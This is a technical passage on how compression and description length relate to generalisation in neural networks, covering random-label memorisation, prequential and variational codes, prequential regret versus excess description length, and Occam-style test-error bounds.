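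| K(θ) | Rules, memorised examples and leftover detail in the weights | Upper bound from compressed weights, or from replay with the data included | Only in part: a small value rules out extensive memorisation, but a large one proves nothing |
| K(θ\|D) | Training code, seed and hardware noise | Upper bound from replay | No, since the same bound covers both |
| K(D\|θ) | What the network leaves unexplained in the data | Upper bound from the log loss | No, since stored labels and a correct rule can both bring it close to zero |
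| K(D) − K(D\|θ) | Information that weights and data share, which is nearly all of K(θ) | Lower bound if the data are coin flips; otherwise no useful bound from the difference | Only if the data contain no rules, or if something else identifies the rules |
| K(f) | The network's behaviour, without redundant detail in the weights | Upper bound from any bound on K(θ) | Yes if the true rule is short; not if the rules themselves take many bits |

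## Random labels and true labels: how far a network shortens them

By the mid-2010s, standard image classifiers had far more weights than training examples and still predicted well on new images. The usual explanation was that the architecture, or penalties such as weight decay that discourage large weights, kept them from memorising. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They replaced every training label with a class drawn at random, so that there was no relationship between images and labels to learn, then trained the same networks on the unchanged images with the same settings.

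The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly. On CIFAR-10, a small version of the Inception network, with 1.6 million weights, got all 50,000 random training labels right and scored 9.78% on the test images, about chance for ten classes. With the true labels and no regularisation, it also got every training label right, but it scored 85.75% on the test images. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels, and it still fitted 91.18% with weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off units during training). Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on true labels.

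When the experimenters randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks again fitted every label, and the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. A network can therefore memorise noise while still using the remaining regularities.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any n outputs on n distinct inputs of d numbers each. The proof projects the inputs onto a line and gives each point a hidden unit whose threshold lies just below it. The lowest point then activates only the first unit, the next point activates the first two, and so on. One can therefore choose the output weights in order, each to fit the next point's label.

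The experiment shows that the architecture alone cannot explain good predictions. If a network could reach only a small set of functions, its training error would have to stay close to its test error, and on random labels both would be about 90%. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) stress in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that this does not refute classical learning theory, because its guarantees assume a restricted set of functions and so don't apply here. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an informative guarantee must also depend on something besides the architecture, such as the size of the weights, compression, or the bias of the training algorithm.

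Many researchers believe that training favours simple functions among those that fit the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the classical theorems concern the simplicity of a whole class of functions, and that no theorem links the simplicity of a single function to good prediction. This seems slightly too strong, because the guarantees discussed later apply to single networks with short codes, provided the code is fixed before seeing the data. But those guarantees don't determine which code to choose, so much of the objection still holds.

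### What a lookup table costs

MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. If someone replaces their labels with random digits, each label carries log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, and together they carry about 199,000 bits. By the counting bound, the chance that some program at least 20 bits shorter than that can print the labels from the images is about one in a million. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, prove a version of this bound for labels and note that it holds for every possible model.

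A two-part code describes a network first, and then the labels with the network's help. An untrained network takes almost no bits to describe, since a seed is enough, but the labels then take the full 199 kilobits. A network that has memorised every label reduces the second part to almost nothing, so the first part must take at least 199 kilobits, or the total would break the bound. If the network has memorised half the labels, each part takes about 100 kilobits. Memorising moves bits from the second part to the first, and the total is never shorter than with an untrained network.

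In practice the total grows, because storing labels in weights takes more bits than storing them directly. In the two-layer construction above, only the 60,000 output weights depend on the labels. At 32 bits each, they take up 1.9 megabits, nearly ten times as much as the labels themselves.

*Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017) makes a related argument with Shannon information. Describing the source of the data takes at most a constant amount of information, while fitting noise takes an amount proportional to the number of examples. A penalty on the information in the weights should therefore prevent memorisation but still allow learning. On CIFAR-10 with random labels, the penalty did stop the network from fitting the labels.

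Blier and Ollivier trained a network on MNIST with random labels, minimising the total number of bits needed to encode the weights and the labels (the variational code, explained below). The total settled at the length of the uniform code, which gives every class the same probability, with no information in the weights. They conclude that networks which fit random labels do not compress them, that the weights contain no information, and that no learning has occurred. The first conclusion is right for every network, but the second is right only for networks trained on this objective, under which memorising a label does not shorten the total. The same network fits the random labels under ordinary training, and its weights must then contain nearly 199 kilobits of information about them. The total is the same in both cases, so memorisation can be detected only from how the bits are divided between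 the weights and the labels.

The third conclusion also needs a qualification, because a code for the labels given the images does not measure what a network learns about the images alone. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks trained on CIFAR-10 images with random labels and then trained further on fresh images. The first stage sometimes helped with the second, so the networks had evidently learned something about the images. Under some conditions it hurt, because the later layers had become too specialised.

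### Sending the true labels

True labels can be compressed, and Blier and Ollivier measured how much. As before, Alice has to send Bob the labels for images they both have, using an architecture agreed in advance. The uniform code takes 199 kilobits for MNIST and 166 for CIFAR-10. Any saving has to come from information the images carry about the labels.

With a two-part code, the sender trains a network, sends its weights, and then sends the labels encoded with the network's probabilities. At 32 bits per weight, the weights of a good CIFAR-10 network take more than 428 megabits, about 2,500 times the length of the uniform code for the labels. Methods designed to fit networks onto phones reduce this to 14 megabits, which is still 83 times the length of the uniform code.

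A better two-part code picks a random low-dimensional subspace of the space of possible weights, using a seed that Bob also has, and trains only the coordinates within it. On MNIST, 290 coordinates are enough for 90% accuracy and take 9.3 kilobits. Blier and Ollivier did not have the training losses, so they left out the bits needed to encode the labels. As a rough estimate, a network that is right 90% of the time and spreads the rest of its probability evenly over the other classes needs another 47 kilobits, for a total of 56. On CIFAR-10, the same estimate for 70% accuracy gives a total of 184 kilobits, slightly more than the uniform code.

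The variational code avoids stating weights more precisely than the data require. Alice and Bob agree on a prior distribution α over the weights, such as a Gaussian centred on zero. Alice trains a second distribution β, with a mean and a width for each weight, and draws the weights θ from it. She sends these weights and then the labels encoded with them. Stating the weights exactly takes many bits, but most are refundable. Alice can use bits of some other message, instead of coin flips, to choose her draw from β. Once Bob has the labels, he can repeat the training, work out β, and read that message off the weights he received. The net length is

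KL(β‖α) + the average over β of log 1/P(labels | images, θ),

where KL(β‖α), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the number of bits it takes to narrow the prior down to β. A weight that keeps its prior distribution costs nothing. A weight whose mean lies one standard deviation from zero, with a width one sixteenth of the prior's, costs about four bits.

Prequential codes send no weights. Grünwald and Roos trace these codes to work by Rissanen and by Philip Dawid in 1984.

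1. Alice and Bob agree on the architecture, the training procedure, a rule for when to stop, and a random seed.
2. Alice sends the first 8 labels with the uniform code, in 27 bits.
3. Both train a network on these 8 examples and obtain identical weights.
4. Alice encodes labels 9 to 16 with the network's probabilities, and Bob decodes them with his copy.
5. Both retrain on all 16 examples, Alice sends the next 16 labels, and the training set keeps doubling until a network trained on 32,768 examples encodes the remaining 27,232 labels.

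The total length is the sum of log 1/P_i(y_i|x_i) over all examples i, where P_i is the network trained on the blocks before example i. Yang and colleagues note that every bit of the message encodes a label, although Bob also ends up with the final network.

Memorising cannot shorten this code, because Alice encodes each label before the network has trained on it. On random labels, the code takes 3.32 bits per label if the network always gives equal probabilities, the same as the uniform code, and Donoway and colleagues show that no other predictor can give a shorter code on average. Overconfident predictions make the code longer. For example, if a network has memorised the earlier labels and gives some class a probability of 99% on each new image, the code takes 8.8 bits per label on average.

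The table lists the code lengths that Blier and Ollivier report, along with the networks' test accuracy. The lengths for the two-part codes cover only the weights. The paper gives two sets of figures for the variational code, and the table shows both where they differ.

| Code | MNIST, kilobits | Test accuracy | CIFAR-10, kilobits | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
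| Two-part, 32-bit weights | over 8,600 | 98.4% | over 428,000 | 92.9% |
| Two-part, compressed weights | over 400 | 98.4% | over 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Two-part, random subspace | over 9.28 | 90% | over 92.8 | 70% |
| Variational | 22.2 or 24.1 | 98.2% or 95.5% | 89.0 | 66.5% or 61.6% |
| Prequential | 4.10 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |
| Prequential with switching | 4.05 | 99.5% | 34.6 | 93.3% |

The prequential code shortens the MNIST labels to 0.021 of their length under a uniform code, or 0.07 bits per label, and the CIFAR-10 labels to 0.27, or 0.9 bits per label.

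Much of the CIFAR-10 figure comes from the early blocks. A large network trained on a few hundred images assigns high probability to wrong labels, and its predictions were worse than uniform for roughly the first 1,000 labels. The total code length stayed above the uniform code's until about 5,000 labels. Switching solves this by letting Alice tell Bob which of several models to use for each block, which adds a negligible number of bits. It saved 11 kilobits, and switching only between stopping times of a single network saved nearly as much.

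### Why the variational codes were so long

The variational code was about twice as long as the prequential one on CIFAR-10 and five or six times as long on MNIST, although the training minimised the variational length directly. Blier and Ollivier call the reason an open problem and suggest several possible causes. The best possible β is the exact Bayesian posterior, the distribution over weights that the prior and the labels imply. Any other β lengthens the code by its divergence from the posterior. Training may fail to find the best β in the family it searches, or every β in that family may be a poor approximation. Blier and Ollivier's β treated the weights as independent Gaussians, whereas the posterior of a neural network probably has a complicated shape with many peaks. Even the exact Bayesian code may be longer than the prequential one.

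They doubted that the prior was to blame, because priors of different widths gave similar results. He and Lin (2020), in *Continual Learning from the Perspective of Compression*, found that the prior did matter for networks that learned to generate MNIST images one digit class at a time. The code was short only when the prior's standard deviation was near 0.1, and it was shortest with no prior term. They also attributed much of the excess length to the gap between a simple β and the true posterior. The results on priors may differ because the tasks did. He and Lin note that the prior matters less as the data grow, and their networks learned from only ten large batches.

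A long code is therefore weak evidence that a network cannot compress the data. The prequential code shows that the networks with the best predictions can compress it, although, as Blier and Ollivier remark, one might conclude the opposite from the variational code alone. The variational results are informative about the networks trained that way, which were smaller and predicted worse, especially on CIFAR-10. They reveal little about ordinary networks, because the variational method did not provide a good code for them.

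Counting parameters is misleading in the same way. The rate given earlier for well-behaved models is half of log n bits per parameter. At that rate, a network with a million weights trained on 50,000 examples would take 7.8 megabits to describe, over 170 times the measured length for CIFAR-10. Deep networks don't satisfy the assumptions behind that rate, such as a fixed number of parameters that the data can determine.

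The prequential code may not give the shortest description either. Finzi and colleagues found that prequential estimates of a model's description length are typically several times higher than those from requential coding, the teacher-and-student scheme described earlier.

### Shorter codes and what they reward

Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, obtained shorter prequential codes by changing how the networks learn. They updated a single network after every small batch and kept replaying earlier examples, instead of retraining from scratch for each block. They also continually adjusted the network's confidence to match how often it was right. Converted to bits, their best results are 3.0 kilobits for MNIST, 32 kilobits for CIFAR-10 (0.19 of the uniform code's length), and 2.8 megabits for ImageNet, where the uniform code takes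 12.8 megabits.

A change in training can thus shorten the code considerably while the dataset stays the same. On CIFAR-10, rescaling the weights inside each layer during training alone shortened the code by more than 8 kilobits. The training method that gives the shortest code does not always give the best final network. On CIFAR-100, a network trained in this incremental way had a test error of 32.0%, compared with 28.1% for the same architecture trained in the ordinary way.

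Another experiment by Bornschein and colleagues shows that prequential code length depends on how quickly a learner generalises as well as on how well it generalises in the end. They combined three MNIST digits, coloured red, green and blue, into one image and used the red digit as the label. After training on 100,000 such images, networks given only the red channel and networks given all three predicted the labels of new images about equally well. But the prequential code was about 430 bits shorter for the red-only network, and nearly all of this difference arose in the first 2,000 examples, before the other networks had learned to ignore the green and blue digits.

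*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* uses prequential codes to predict which features a network will learn. The total code length is a fixed number of bits to describe the predictor, plus some bits per example to correct its errors. Suppose that a predictor based on a digit's shape takes 3,000 more bits to describe than one based on its colour, but needs 0.3 fewer bits per label. Colour then gives the shorter total below 10,000 examples, and shape gives the shorter total above that. The experiments used MNIST digits with a colour that correlated with the label and small watermarks that revealed which environment an image came from. As the training set grew, the networks switched features in the order the theory predicted. A short code doesn't guarantee that a network has learned the intended rule, because with little data the shortest description may rely on a shortcut that fails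 when the colours change.

### Counting the learner

All these figures assume that Bob already has the training program. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, add its complexity to obtain an upper bound on the complexity of the data. If T is the learner, including its architecture, settings and seed, then in the present set-up

K(Y|X) ≤ prequential code length + K(T) + O(1).

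Without the second term, one could cheat by writing the labels into T, which would then predict all of them with almost no additional bits. *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024) suggests bounding the length of the learner by that of its source code plus all the libraries it needs. That term often cancels when methods are compared, since their code may differ by only a few lines.

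For small datasets, however, the learner accounts for most of the bound. The code compresses the MNIST labels to 4.10 kilobits, or about 500 bytes, which is 195 kilobits less than the uniform code needs. The total is therefore shorter only if the learner fits into 24 kilobytes. A compact program written for one architecture might fit, but a general deep-learning library would not. Blier and Ollivier say that networks compress the labels even when the model is included, but they count only the weights, not the program that trains them. On ImageNet, including the program makes little difference, because the code saves 10 megabits, 25 times the size of the 50-kilobyte training program of the previous section.

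Elmoznino and colleagues mainly study learners that are themselves trained. A language model that predicts each item in a sequence from the earlier ones is one such learner, and its total log loss on a sequence is exactly a prequential code length. It can't compress many different datasets by storing any one of them. In experiments on small synthetic tasks, such learners generalised better from few examples than networks trained only to fit the examples, although they could fail on unfamiliar tasks.

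The bound applies to any object computable from the images and labels, including a lookup table. Suppose a table lists the correct label of every MNIST training image and returns a blank for any other image. It has memorised the training labels and can't classify new images. Given the training images, a program can print this table by decoding Alice's message, so the table's conditional complexity is at most 4.10 kilobits plus the length of the learner and a constant. This complexity is low only because the labels follow from the images by rules that some other learner can find.

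The low complexity of a trained network given the images therefore doesn't show that the network generalises. The evidence for generalisation comes from the protocol, in which the learner has to predict each block of labels before training on it. A short prequential code means that the learner predicted unseen examples well as its training set grew. The code's length separates learners that generalise from learners that only memorise, but it measures the training procedure rather than one particular set of weights.

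## Splitting the code length: prequential regret and excess description length

A prequential code describes the training labels, but once Bob has decoded them he can also reconstruct the final network. Two papers from 2026 try to measure how much of the message describes the network. Both subtract from its length the number of bits the labels would take if Bob had the final network from the start, but they count those bits differently.

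Let L be the prequential code length of n training labels. Let ℓ_train be the final network's average log loss in bits on the training examples, and ℓ_test its average on new examples. Yang and colleagues subtract the training loss, which gives the prequential regret:

R = L − n × ℓ_train.

Donoway and colleagues subtract the test loss, which gives the excess description length:

EDL = L − n × ℓ_test.

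The code length L cancels when we subtract one equation from the other, leaving

R = EDL + n × (ℓ_test − ℓ_train).

The bracketed term is the generalisation gap in loss. This identity holds for every network and dataset, however the network was trained. If the gap is zero, regret and EDL are equal.

### Which description length the regret bounds

Some papers, such as *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat the regret as the network's description length, although the regret doesn't bound K(θ) in general. Yang and colleagues therefore ask which description length it does bound.

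Suppose we keep the training images X fixed, draw the labels Y again and again from their true distribution, and train a network each time. The final weights θ vary with the labels. Let T be the resulting joint distribution of labels and weights. For deterministic training, the theorem states that

average R ≥ H(θ|X) + KL(P‖Q).

Here H(θ|X) is the entropy of the final weights, which is the average length of the best code for them if the receiver knows the images and T. P is the true distribution of the labels given the images, and Q is the distribution over whole label sequences that corresponds to the prequential code. If training has random elements, the mutual information I(Y; θ|X) replaces H(θ|X).

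The proof needs one condition. The final network must give the training labels at least as high a probability as T(Y|X, θ), the probability of those labels given that training ended at θ. Then

R = log [P_θ(Y|X) / Q(Y|X)] ≥ log [T(Y|X, θ) / P(Y|X)] + log [P(Y|X) / Q(Y|X)],

where P_θ is the final network's distribution. The average of the first term on the right is the mutual information, and the average of the other is the divergence KL(P‖Q), which is never negative.

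According to Yang and colleagues, the condition holds if the network fits its labels almost perfectly and many different label sequences lead to the same weights. It fails if the network underfits or if it memorises so strongly that the weights nearly identify the labels and T(Y|X, θ) is close to one. Nobody can check the condition directly, because T has no formula for a real network.

The condition is probably stricter than this suggests. Changing one label changes the gradients, so at least one of the millions of 32-bit weights would almost certainly end up different. The exact weights then identify the labels even in a network that generalises perfectly, so T(Y|X, θ) is one and the condition requires a training loss of exactly zero.

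Fortunately, a slightly weaker bound needs no condition at all. The average of L is H(Y|X) + KL(P‖Q), and the weights cannot hold more information about the labels than the labels contain. Subtracting the training loss gives

average R ≥ I(Y; θ|X) + KL(P‖Q) − average of n × ℓ_train.

If a network encodes its 50,000 training labels in 500 bits, the original bound is wrong by at most about 500 bits, even if the network has memorised every label. The correction can be larger with label smoothing, which Yang and colleagues used to train their CIFAR-100 networks. Their smoothing sets the target probability of the correct class at 0.901 instead of 1. A network that meets this target exactly needs 0.15 bits per label, or 7,500 bits in total.

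This derivation also shows that the theorem bounds only H(θ|X), the information that the weights hold about noise in the labels. H(θ|X) is the length of a code for someone who already knows how labels depend on images. If the images determine the labels, that person can work out the labels, run the training and obtain the weights, so the entropy is zero whatever the network has learned. The regret then consists entirely of the divergence term, which is the extra code length from not knowing the rule in advance. H(θ|X) is a sensible measure of memorisation, but for cleanly labelled photographs the regret may be thousands of bits while H(θ|X) is close to zero.

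Yang and colleagues then derive a guarantee on test error. They pool the training and test examples, split them at random, and apply a theorem by Blum and Langford, which limits the test errors of any labelling that has a short description in a code fixed before the split. Their code for the weights depends on which images are in the training set, so it must also specify the split. With 50,000 training and 10,000 test examples, specifying the split takes about 39,000 bits.

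Stating the split makes the guarantee vacuous. Suppose a network gets every training example right and every test example wrong. If there are S possible splits, the chance that a random split puts exactly the examples the network gets wrong in the test set is 1/S. The theorem rules out only outcomes less likely than a threshold, and the bits needed to state the split are enough to push that threshold below 1/S. The guarantee therefore allows a test error of 100%, even if the regret is zero. The same calculation applies to networks that make some training errors, and the paper's separate guarantee for random training fails for the same reason.

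### The correlation with the generalisation gap

The experiments don't depend on the theorem. Yang and colleagues trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of three depths, three strengths of weight decay, three batch sizes, four seeds and five random subsets of 15,000 images. They encoded the labels in up to 40 blocks of growing size and carried the weights over from one block to the next. Among networks with a training accuracy above 85%, the regret per example had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with the generalisation gap in both loss and error.

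The estimate of weight information mentioned earlier reached only 0.25 and 0.08. Yang and colleagues took these figures from work by Kawaguchi and colleagues on the same grid of settings. A stronger competitor, which adds the information in a layer's activations to the information in the weights, reached 0.84 for the gap in loss and 0.72 for the gap in error. By rank correlation, the regret only slightly outperformed the best alternative on the gap in loss, with 0.88 against 0.85.

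On CIFAR-100, the correlations for 99 networks of varying depth, weight decay and dropout were also above 0.9. The three networks with negative regret were small, had very strong weight decay, and reached training accuracies below 25%. In those runs, the final network used more bits to encode the labels after training on them than earlier networks had used to encode the same labels before training on them.

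How much of the correlation follows from the identity? Dividing the identity by n gives

R/n = EDL/n + generalisation gap,

so the predictor contains the quantity it is supposed to predict. If EDL per example were the same for all networks, the correlation with the gap in loss would be exactly 1. If it varied independently of the gap and just as widely, the correlation would still be 0.71. A correlation of 0.92 would result if EDL varied independently with a little over 40% of the gap's spread. None of these figures requires the regret to measure the complexity of anything.

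Still, the identity does not guarantee a high correlation, because EDL could fall as the gap rises. If the final network became overconfident on new images but its training loss stayed the same, the gap would widen and EDL would drop by the same amount, leaving the regret unchanged. The regret per example is the average prequential loss minus the training loss, and the gap is the test loss minus the training loss. The training loss is the only term they share, so differences in how well networks fit their training data move both quantities together by construction. Among networks that fit almost perfectly, this term hardly varies, and the correlation must come from a similarity between prequential loss and test loss.

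That resemblance is expected. With 40 blocks, the last block on CIFAR-10 contains about 1,800 images, which a network trained on the other 13,200 has to predict. This is an ordinary validation test, with the same settings as the final network and only slightly less data. Computing the regret requires no separate held-out set, but each example serves as held-out data once before the network trains on it. This probably also explains the correlation with the gap in error, which the identity does not cover. A stricter test would compare the regret with the loss on the last block alone. If that loss correlated equally well with the gap, the regret's correlation would be no evidence that description length explains generalisation.

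### Subtracting the test loss instead

Donoway and colleagues designed EDL to measure the information in the training data that improves predictions on new data. When Alice encodes a label, the network has not yet trained on it, so its expected code length is the current network's loss on new examples. It follows that

average EDL = n × (average test loss along the run − final test loss),

where the average along the run covers the networks that encoded the labels, one for each label.

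The average EDL cannot be negative if no training update raises the expected loss on new examples. Donoway and colleagues call a training algorithm with this property population-monotonic. Gradient descent on a convex loss satisfies the condition with a suitable learning rate, as does training that stops before overfitting. They warn that large learning rates, training for too long, and memorising at the expense of generalisation can violate it. The guarantee therefore does not cover some of the cases where measuring memorisation would be most useful.

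In one of their toy models, a task consists of K unrelated concepts, and the loss on each falls by Δ bits once the learner has seen one example of it. The expected EDL grows with the square of the number of examples for small datasets, and levels off at KΔ bits once the learner has seen every concept. With 1,000 concepts of three bits each, that is 3,000 bits. The concepts might be 1,000 arbitrary facts that a network stores one by one. EDL counts them in full because they come up again in the test data. This agrees with the definition of memorisation used here, since facts that recur belong to the process that generates the data.

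### Ten thousand labels, random and structured

In another of the toy models, the average EDL is zero when the labels are random. A learner that always assigns equal probability to k classes needs log k bits for each label, in both training and test data, so the difference is zero. The result also holds for a network that has stored every training label but still assigns equal probabilities on new images.

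For other memorisers, the proof shows only that EDL is at most the prequential code length minus n log k bits. Its lower bound relies on the non-negativity theorem, which does not apply to these learners. Equal probabilities give the lowest possible test loss on random labels, so a population-monotonic learner that starts with equal probabilities must keep assigning them to new images. A network that has fitted random labels may well make confident guesses instead.

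A set of 10,000 random labels in ten classes contains 33.2 kilobits of information. A network trains on each label once while its predictions are still close to uniform, so the prequential code takes 33.2 kilobits. Many further passes over the data reduce the training loss to almost zero. The final network gives some class a probability of 99% on each new image, so its test loss is 8.8 bits per label, as in the earlier example, or 88.3 kilobits for 10,000 labels. EDL is therefore 33.2 − 88.3 = −55.1 kilobits.

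The result depends on the protocol. If the learner instead trains to a low loss on each block before encoding the next, as in the experiments of Yang and colleagues, it is overconfident almost from the beginning, and the prequential code takes about 88.3 kilobits. EDL is then close to zero, but the regret is 88.3 kilobits, even though the weights can hold at most 33.2 kilobits of information about the labels.

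If the labels follow a rule, a network that learns it steadily might encode them in 5.0 kilobits and finish with a loss of 0.01 bits per training label and 0.1 bits per new label. Another network might guess throughout the first pass and learn the rule only in later passes. The table shows all five cases, in kilobits for 10,000 labels and ignoring the first block.

| Labels | Learner | Prequential code | Training loss × n | Test loss × n | Regret | EDL | Gap × n |
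|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Stores them, stays uniform on new images | 33.2 | 0 | 33.2 | 33.2 | 0 | 33.2 |
| Random | Stores them, becomes overconfident after the first pass | 33.2 | 0 | 88.3 | 33.2 | −55.1 | 88.3 |
| Random | Stores them, overconfident throughout | 88.3 | 0 | 88.3 | 88.3 | 0 | 88.3 |
| Structured | Learns the rule steadily | 5.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 4.0 | 0.9 |
| Structured | Finds the rule only in later passes | 33.2 | 0 | 0 | 33.2 | 33.2 | 0 |

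The regret is 33.2 kilobits both for a network that has only memorised random labels and for one that has found the rule late. Regret can be computed without a test set, but it counts rules and memorised detail together. Excess description length (EDL) separates the two networks. It is zero or less for the one that memorised and 33.2 kilobits for the one that found the rule.

EDL can do this only because it uses held-out data, and anyone with held-out data can already see which network predicts new labels. EDL adds a scale in bits but is less precise, because it multiplies any error in the test loss by n. With 1,000 test examples whose losses have a standard deviation of one bit, the test loss is uncertain by about 0.03 bits and EDL by about 300 bits.

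An EDL near zero is also ambiguous. A pretrained network that already follows the rule encodes the labels in very few bits and has almost no loss at the end, so its EDL is close to zero. A network that has memorised random labels and stayed uniform elsewhere also has an EDL close to zero. The gap distinguishes these two cases, but it doesn't count memorised bits either. For the overconfident networks it is 88.3 kilobits, more than twice the information in the labels.

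A positive EDL also doesn't give the length of the rule. The slow learner's rule might be a 500-bit program, whereas the learner's EDL of 33.2 kilobits is the number of bits it received before it could predict well. Finzi and colleagues give a more general reason to expect overestimates. They show that subtracting the final loss approximates their requential code with a fixed teacher. A teacher that changes along with the student can stay close to the student's predictions, so the teacher's choices take fewer bits to record.

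The space a network needs to store what it has learned is yet another quantity. David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, measured it for adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a frozen language model and trained during fine-tuning. They compressed each adapter and looked for the fewest bits per adapter weight that kept at least 90% of the improvement in loss on held-out data. For a fixed amount of training, this number rose with the amount of distinct content in the data, but the data's description length did not determine it. It also depended on the frozen model, and even the ranking of the datasets could change from one model to another.

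### What a single example can contribute

Donoway and colleagues want to use EDL to tell whether fine-tuning has taught a language model something new or only elicited an ability it already had. To explain how elicitation can work with very little data, they describe a learner with m equally likely candidate rules. A diagnostic example is consistent with only one rule, so it removes log m bits of uncertainty. They state in a proposition that a label with k possible values then contributes log k bits to EDL, while generalisation improves by log m bits.

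The proposition assumes that exactly one rule predicts the observed label and that m/k rules predict each possible label. Together these assumptions imply that m = k, so the two amounts are equal and the example contributes no more than its label contains.

Without the assumption of equal shares, a binary label can remove many bits of uncertainty, but only if it is surprising. Suppose that out of 1,024 candidate rules, one predicts "yes" for a certain input and the others predict "no". The learner gives "yes" a probability of 1/1,024. If the answer is "yes", the label takes 10 bits to encode and removes 10 bits of uncertainty. The final loss is zero, so EDL is also 10 bits, which contradicts the paper's claim that a binary label contributes at most one. However, if the rules are equally likely, the answer is "yes" only once in 1,024 times, and this example provides 0.011 bits of information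 on average. For a learner of this kind, the code length of a label always equals the uncertainty it removes, and the average for a binary label cannot exceed one bit.

That is enough for the argument about elicitation. One bit can identify which of two rules already in a pretrained model applies, which can then save up to a bit on every later label where the rules disagree. So a large improvement is possible even when the EDL is small.

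*Bits That Count*, apparently the companion paper with the experiments, reports this pattern in several families of language models and on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and multi-step reasoning. In many cases, if a model already had an ability, a few bits from a single example were enough to bring out a large share of its best performance. Teaching a new ability to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information. In a preview of the experiments, Donoway and colleagues add that first teaching a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication, reduced the information it needed for the target task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

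The preview also includes a control in which EDL fell to nearly zero when the experimenters randomly permuted the labels. This fits the proposition about random labels, but unless the models memorised the permuted labels, it doesn't test whether EDL excludes memorised information. To measure the most a model can extract from a dataset, Donoway and colleagues recommend stopping training before the model overfits, when it may have memorised very little. A stricter control would continue training until the model fitted the permuted labels. If the model became overconfident only after the first pass, its EDL should fall well below zero.

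## Test-error guarantees for networks that compress well

Computing the excess description length requires held-out data, but a short description of the network can sometimes replace that data. A theorem shows that if a classifier makes few errors on its training examples and a short program can print it, its error on new examples is almost certainly low too. This theorem is the strongest argument that low complexity explains generalisation.

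### Deriving the Occam bound

Let h be a classifier, R(h) its error rate on new examples, and R_train(h) its error rate on n training examples drawn independently from the same source. Suppose first that someone picks h before seeing the data. The training error is then an average of n independent zeros and ones, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average is likely to fall below its expected value:

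the chance that R(h) ≥ R_train(h) + t is at most e^(−2nt²).

With 50,000 examples, the chance that the training error is too low by a percentage point or more is below one in 20,000.

Training, however, picks h after seeing the data, and among the vast number of possible classifiers some fit the examples by luck. The proof therefore has to cover all of them at once. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, do this by dividing up a total failure probability δ, such as 5%. Each h gets the share δ × 2^−K(h). By the Kraft inequality, the weights 2^−K(h) sum to at most 1, so the shares sum to at most δ. For each h, we then choose the margin t that makes Hoeffding's probability equal to its share:

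e^(−2nt²) = δ × 2^−K(h).

The chance that at least one classifier exceeds its margin is at most the sum of the shares, a step known as the union bound. Solving for t shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h satisfies

R(h) ≤ R_train(h) + √[(K(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

This is the Occam bound. The factor ln 2 converts K from bits to nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

The proof would fail for plain complexity because the weights would sum to infinity. Roughly 2^k strings have a plain complexity near k, each with a weight of 2^−k, so every value of k adds about the same amount to the sum. In practice, making a compressed file self-delimiting avoids this problem and adds few bits, about 27 for a file of 10,000 bits.

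With 50,000 examples and δ = 5%, a network that compresses to 10 kilobits gets a penalty of 0.26. The penalty reaches 1 at 144 kilobits, or 2.9 bits per example, and from there the guarantee is uninformative because no error rate exceeds 1. At 500 kilobits the penalty is 1.86. The number of weights does not appear in the formula, so a large network gets the same penalty as a small one if their descriptions are equally short. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which every classifier in a finite class gets a code of the same length and making the class a million times larger adds only 20 bits to that length.

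They also prove a stronger version for classifiers with no training errors. A classifier with true error ε gets all n examples right with probability (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). Dividing up δ as before gives

R(h) ≤ (K(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n,

or 0.14 for the network of 10 kilobits. Musat derives versions of both bounds in which the weight norm takes the place of K.

A network that has only memorised random labels cannot get a misleadingly low error bound. With two classes, 50,000 random labels take 50 kilobits to encode, so the Occam bound is at least 0.59, which is above the true error of 0.5. With ten classes, the labels take 166 kilobits and the bound exceeds 1.

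The theorem holds for any universal machine fixed before the data are drawn. The rigged machine V, which stores the training set, gives a lookup table a very short program, but its weights 2^−K(h) depend on the data, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply. The guarantee from prequential regret had a related problem, because its code depended on which images were in the training set. An awkward machine chosen in advance makes the penalty larger, but the guarantee still holds. Language dependence is therefore a smaller problem here than it is for K as an absolute measure of compression. The architecture and random seed can also be given to the machine without counting toward K(h), since both exist before the data.

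PAC-Bayes bounds extend the argument from one network to a distribution β over networks. With a prior α fixed in advance, KL(β‖α) replaces K(h) ln 2, and the bound limits the average error of networks drawn from β. This divergence is also the net code length of the weights in the variational code. If β puts all its probability on a single network, the bound reduces to the Occam bound, apart from small terms.

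### Image classifiers in about a kilobyte

Writing out an image classifier's 11 million 32-bit weights without compression would give a penalty of 49. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) used a standard pipeline for compressing networks and obtained the first informative guarantees for networks of practical size. Its upper bound on ImageNet error was 96.5%, compared with 99.9% for guessing, and the paper describes its bounds as far from tight.

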